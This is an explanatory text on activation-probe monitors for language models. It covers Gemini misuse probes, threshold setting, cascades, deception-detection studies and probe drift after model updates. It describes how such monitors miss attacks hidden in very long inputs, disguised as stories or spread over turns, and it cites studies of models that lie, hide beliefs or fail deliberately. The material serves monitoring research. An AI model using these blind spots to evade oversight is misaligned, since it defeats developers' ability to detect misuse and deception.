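A probe can beat every baseline on held-out texts and still fail in use, because the held-out texts usually come from the same collection as the training texts. The researcher's 400 test reviews are film reviews like the 1,600 she trained on, and none can be longer than the 1,024 tokens that GPT-2 small accepts. A deployed model receives chats, code, pasted documents and, in Gemini's case, inputs of up to about a million tokens. Researchers call this difference between training inputs and inputs in use a distribution shift. Kumar's pirate and robot styles were one example, and Google DeepMind's study of probes on Gemini measured a much larger one.

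### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues built probes to flag messages that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. Security staff and students have good reasons to ask similar questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, so harmful and harmless messages share much of their vocabulary. The team trained the probes on about 3,200 short texts and deliberately left out several kinds of input.

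| Texts | Used for training | Used to set the threshold | Used in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short messages | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmless security questions | yes | no | yes |
| Short attack requests | yes | yes | yes |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | yes | no | yes |
| Long ordinary inputs | no | no | yes |
| Long inputs containing an attack request | no | no | yes |
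| Attack requests disguised to get past filters | no | no | yes |

No message appears in more than one column. The ordinary messages used for training came from one Google product, and the other ordinary messages came from another. The team set the threshold on ordinary messages unrelated to coding, then tested only on coding messages.

The long inputs average more than 900,000 tokens. The team made them by adding public code repositories on related subjects to short coding questions. For the harmful versions, they placed an attack request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.

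The team chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted error on the data set aside for this purpose:

weighted error = (w₁ × error₁ + w₂ × error₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Each error is the share of one kind of text that the probe gets wrong. The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary messages, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. An extra 0.1 percentage points of false alarms on ordinary messages therefore counts as much as an extra percentage point of missed attacks. The weights reflect how rare attacks are, and they strongly affect the results. In an earlier version of the study, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1, the same kind of probe gave false alarms on 0.2% of ordinary messages instead of 0.7%, but missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%.

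### How a long input hides a short request

The team's averaged linear probe can miss a harmful request in a long input because the ordinary tokens dilute its score. Suppose the request takes up 100 tokens, and the probe gives each of them a score of 5 and every ordinary token a score of −1. In a message of 200 tokens, the average score is (500 − 100)/200 = 2. In an input of 900,000 tokens, it is (500 − 899,900)/900,000, or about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for an input with no request in it.

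An attention probe takes a weighted average instead, and learns which tokens deserve more weight. It first passes each activation x through a small neural network to get a shorter list y, then computes

score = a₁(v·y₁) + a₂(v·y₂) + … + aₙ(v·yₙ), where aⱼ = e^(q·yⱼ) / (e^(q·y₁) + … + e^(q·yₙ))

Training sets the vector q, which determines each token's weight, and the vector v, which determines its score. The full probe adds up the results from several such pairs. If each token of the request gets 400 times the weight of an ordinary token, the request has 99.8% of the total weight in the short message, and the score is close to 5. In the long input, the request has 40,000 / (40,000 + 899,900), or 4.3%, of the weight, and the score is about −0.74. The extra weight raises the score, but not enough to offset about 900,000 ordinary tokens.

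The probe that the team selected for most of its experiments uses the same weights, but only within a window of ten consecutive tokens. It computes the weighted average for every window and takes the highest:

score = the largest, over all windows, of (Σ aⱼ(v·yⱼ)) / (Σ aⱼ)

A window that lies inside the request scores 5 however long the rest of the input is. But a long input has more windows that could score high by accident. If one harmless window in ten million crosses the threshold, and the windows are independent, about one 200-token message in 50,000 triggers a false alarm, compared with about 9% of 900,000-token inputs.

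The team also tested a probe that takes the highest moving average of a linear probe's token scores. Each token's moving average is half its own score plus half the previous average. Another design, MultiMax, takes the highest token score for each v and adds these up.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long inputs with an attack missed | False alarms, short ordinary messages | False alarms, long ordinary inputs | Weighted error, all tests |
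|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.05% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
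| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked directly | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, asked directly | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 3.7% |

On short messages, the plain attention probe looks nearly as good as the window probe and has fewer false alarms, but on long inputs it misses 88% of the attacks. Public benchmarks would have been misleading too. On standard classification datasets, where training and test texts come from the same source, the plain attention probe was at or near the top when the team trained its probe designs using the open-weight Gemma 2 9B.

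Training the attention probe on long inputs fixes the problem but costs 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fit in the training chips' memory. At two bytes per number, a text that fills GPT-2 small's 1,024-token context produces 1.6 megabytes of activations at one layer. A million-token text in a model as wide as the largest GPT-3 would produce about 25 gigabytes. The window probe avoids this cost because it needs only short training texts.

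The window probe's weighted error is close to that of the two larger Gemini models, and the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. But it missed 26% of the attacks that build up over several turns, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also missed 42% of requests that another model had rewritten as stories, compared with 21% for Flash. On harmless security questions, it raised false alarms 7% of the time, compared with 14% for Flash.

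These comparisons are quite noisy. For each probe design, the team trained 100 copies from different random starting weights and kept the best on the separate data, and another 100 copies would have given a somewhat different result. Still, the design mattered far more than the starting weights. For the median copy, switching from the averaged linear probe to the best design cut the weighted error from 6.4% to 2.5%, while picking the best of 100 copies typically lowered it by 0.3 points.

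### False alarms when attacks are rare

A false-alarm rate of 0.7% sounds low, but suppose that 100 of every million messages are attacks. With the window probe's rates on short messages, the company gets

attacks caught: 100 × (1 − 0.086) ≈ 91

false alarms: 999,900 × 0.007 ≈ 7,000

Only about one flagged message in 78 is an attack. If the company blocked every flagged message, it would turn away 7,000 harmless users to stop 91 attackers. For half the flagged messages to be real attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to fall 77-fold, to about 0.009%, without the probe missing more attacks.

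AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. A false-alarm rate as low as 0.009% is also hard to measure. At that rate, the 33,132 ordinary short messages in the Gemini test set would produce about three false alarms, too few to tell it from a rate of 0.02%. The researcher's 400 reviews are far too few to measure it.

The standard remedy is a cascade, in which the probe handles the clear cases and a language model checks the rest. It uses two thresholds:

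- below the lower threshold, the system treats the message as harmless
- above the upper threshold, it treats the message as an attack
- between them, it asks the language model

When the cascade sent about 8% of messages to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its weighted error was lower than that of either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every message. The gain may be slightly inflated because they compared thresholds on the test data, and the error bars of most settings overlap.

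In the example with a million messages, the company could instead send all 7,091 flagged messages to Flash. If Flash's mistakes were unrelated to the probe's, about 21 false alarms and 83 real attacks would remain, for under 1% of the cost of checking every message. But Flash is probably more likely to wrongly flag a harmless message if the probe did too, so there would be more false alarms than this.

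Errors in setting the threshold can go unnoticed for a long time. Apollo Research reported that a probe on Llama 3.3 70B caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the published code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73%. The correction did not change the probe's AUROC.

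### Why lie detection results disagree

Studies of deception probes published in 2026 seem to contradict each other. One study used five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and three sets of dialogues released by Apollo Research. In one set the model plays a deceptive character, in another it hides insider trading, and in the third it deliberately answers questions badly. Probes had an average AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out dialogues from the set they were trained on. Across the 30 tests on a different set, the average was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

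A probe trained on role-play gave AUROCs of 0.16 to 0.27 on the deliberate failures, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than the failures. Reversing the probe's sign would have helped, but nobody could know to do that without labelled examples from the new set. The probe may have learned something about format, since the role-play dialogues are free conversation and the deliberate failures are multiple-choice answers.

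Kumar found much the same on Gemma 3. His probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on the kind of deception they were trained on, but averaged 0.52 over the 24 tests on another kind. Switching to the layer that worked best for the new kind did not help.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports the opposite result. The team trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data. Each label records whether the model's last reply contradicts something established earlier in the conversation. Most transcripts are an existing dialogue followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the reply "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is a lie after a false answer and the truth after an honest one, so a probe can't do well from the reply alone. The labels depend only on the text, so the team could reuse them for every model.

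The probes were tested on nine open-weight models, the largest with hundreds of billions of parameters, and on tasks unlike those in the training data. In some runs from two collections of simulated office and coding work, the model was instructed to do an extra task that its user hadn't asked for, and the probe had to identify the steps it took toward that task. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that read the same steps as text.

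Every type of probe did much worse on the smallest model of each family, while on the largest models most AUROCs were above 0.90. Rewording the follow-up question changed the AUROC by up to 0.33 on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more.

The two experiments differ in so many ways that no single cause can be isolated:

| | Test on small models | FIBS |
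|---|---|---|
| Training transcripts per probe | fewer than 1,000 | about 153,000 |
| Kinds of data in training | one | 28 |
| Layers read | one, at 27.5% of the depth | six, from 30% to 90% of the depth |
| Where the probe reads | average over the reply | final exchange, after a standard question |
| Who wrote the transcripts | another model | almost always another model |

As the last row shows, both studies trained mostly on text that the probed model did not write, so this can't explain why their results differ. The amount of data clearly matters. Hollinsworth and colleagues got a lower AUROC when they trained on fewer transcripts, and it was still rising when they reached the full set. But they always drew equally from all 28 families, so their experiment doesn't test whether variety matters. Kumar's retraining with several writing styles is better evidence that it does, though the change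 of layer seems to account for most of the recovery on his largest model.

The design of the probe seems to matter less. On most of the larger models, a set of plain linear probes scored within 0.05 of the most elaborate design. The exception was Kimi K3, where probes that read many layers and tokens scored 0.98 and the linear probes scored 0.89.

Model size is a plausible cause too, but parameter count is a crude measure of capability. Cooney and colleagues cite a ranking that places Qwen 3.5 2B, when it reasons before answering, above the much older Llama 3.3 70B. A 9-billion-parameter model from 2026 may therefore represent its own falsehoods far more clearly than the Llama and Gemma models of similar size in the small-model test. Neither study ran the most informative experiment, which would be to train probes on FIBS for those older models and test them on Apollo's three sets.

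A probe's accuracy also depends on the type of lie. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When a prompt told the model to lie, all four detectors improved as models became more capable. They then trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. The median balanced accuracy of the two activation probes and a classifier based on log-probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.50.

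Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on seven of these models and one of their own. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight, just above 0.80 on two, and 0.63 on a model trained to fail at maths. Part of the improvement over the earlier result may come from using AUROC instead of balanced accuracy, which needs a threshold that AUROC doesn't. They also kept only lies that were visible in the model's written reasoning, which may have selected the clearer cases. The probes did no better than comparing the log-probabilities of the model's "Yes" and "No" answers to the follow-up question. That comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913, and the best type of probe had 0.908.

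FIBS also does not solve the problem of setting a threshold. In the office and coding tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the threshold that gave a 1% false-alarm rate on the test data itself. This measures how well the scores separate the two classes, but a developer has to choose the threshold before the real traffic arrives. On the longer coding runs, they needed a more specific follow-up question to keep false alarms down, and they name false alarms as a likely obstacle to deployment.

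### When the model changes under the probe

Companies update their models often, and an update shifts the activations even when the inputs stay the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then froze the probes and tested them after 12 kinds of update.

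Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43–54% of cases, and in about 14% the AUROC fell below 0.70. The damage also depended on the property being probed. Across all updates, 57% of the personal-data probes had a large drop, compared with 8% of the refusal probes.

Even a small amount of further training can make an existing probe less reliable. When Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 256 examples of refusing harmful requests, a frozen safety probe's score fell by 8.1 points.

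*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* moved safety probes from base models to their distilled and instruction-tuned successors. The probes' AUROC on the same benchmark changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, although the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. A rotation by an angle θ leaves cos θ of the separation along the old direction, which is 82% at 35 degrees, so the old probe can still do well. However, on another benchmark the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, so a probe can transfer well and still be inaccurate.

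Probes can keep working through part of a model's original training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes on intermediate checkpoints of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. On later checkpoints, the probes' AUROCs were 0.716 to 0.768. A probe that adjusts the model's own weights did worse, and its AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 in one case.

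Differences in method may explain much of the disagreement. Duan probed only the last token of a chat prompt, at six fixed layers. The probes that still worked after instruction tuning and distillation used activations averaged over several tokens, at a layer chosen for its performance. That approach is probably more stable.

Even when a probe still ranks requests well on a new model, its old threshold may give a different false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the threshold of a harmful-request probe to give 1% false alarms, then replaced the model with its next public version. In 11 of 18 cases, the false-alarm rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, so all 18 cases would have passed Duan's criteria, which use only AUROC.

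| Update | AUROC before and after | Attacks caught before and after | False-alarm rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruction-tuned | 0.917, 0.911 | 40%, 79% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.978, 0.973 | 74%, 37% | about 0.05% |

On the instruction-tuned Mistral, the probe would have started flagging one in seven harmless messages. On the newer instruct version, it would have lost half its detections without users noticing.

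If harmless messages have normally distributed scores, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average flags 1% of them. An update that raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations leaves the threshold only 1.03 standard deviations above the new average, so it flags 15%. The AUROC doesn't change, because the scores of harmful messages rise by the same amount. Shire and Kim found that changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores explained most of what they saw.

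The developer can correct the threshold without new labels. They keep a set of messages known to be harmless, run them through the updated model, score them with the old probe and reset the threshold so that 1% of them score above it. With 1,000 stored messages, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in the nine cases from the first part of the study. The stored messages have to resemble current traffic.

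Resetting the threshold can't help if the update has damaged the probe's ranking. The developer can check this by scoring the old labelled examples, including harmful ones, on the new model. If the AUROC has dropped, one option is to fit a stitch that maps the new model's activations back to the old model's. In Duan's tests this repaired all 111 probes that needed it, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or got above 0.70. Shire and Kim found that such maps can leave the false-alarm rate well off target, so the threshold needs resetting afterwards. The other option is to train a new probe on the old labelled texts, which recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in a smaller sample of Duan's cases.

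A model trained from scratch, such as GPT-3 after GPT-2, needs a new probe, with the layer and threshold chosen again. Wu and Wei's formulas give a rough idea of the error to expect if the new model belongs to a family they fitted. The developer also has to rerun the tests on long inputs, unfamiliar styles and ordinary traffic, using longer test texts if the new model accepts longer inputs than the old one.
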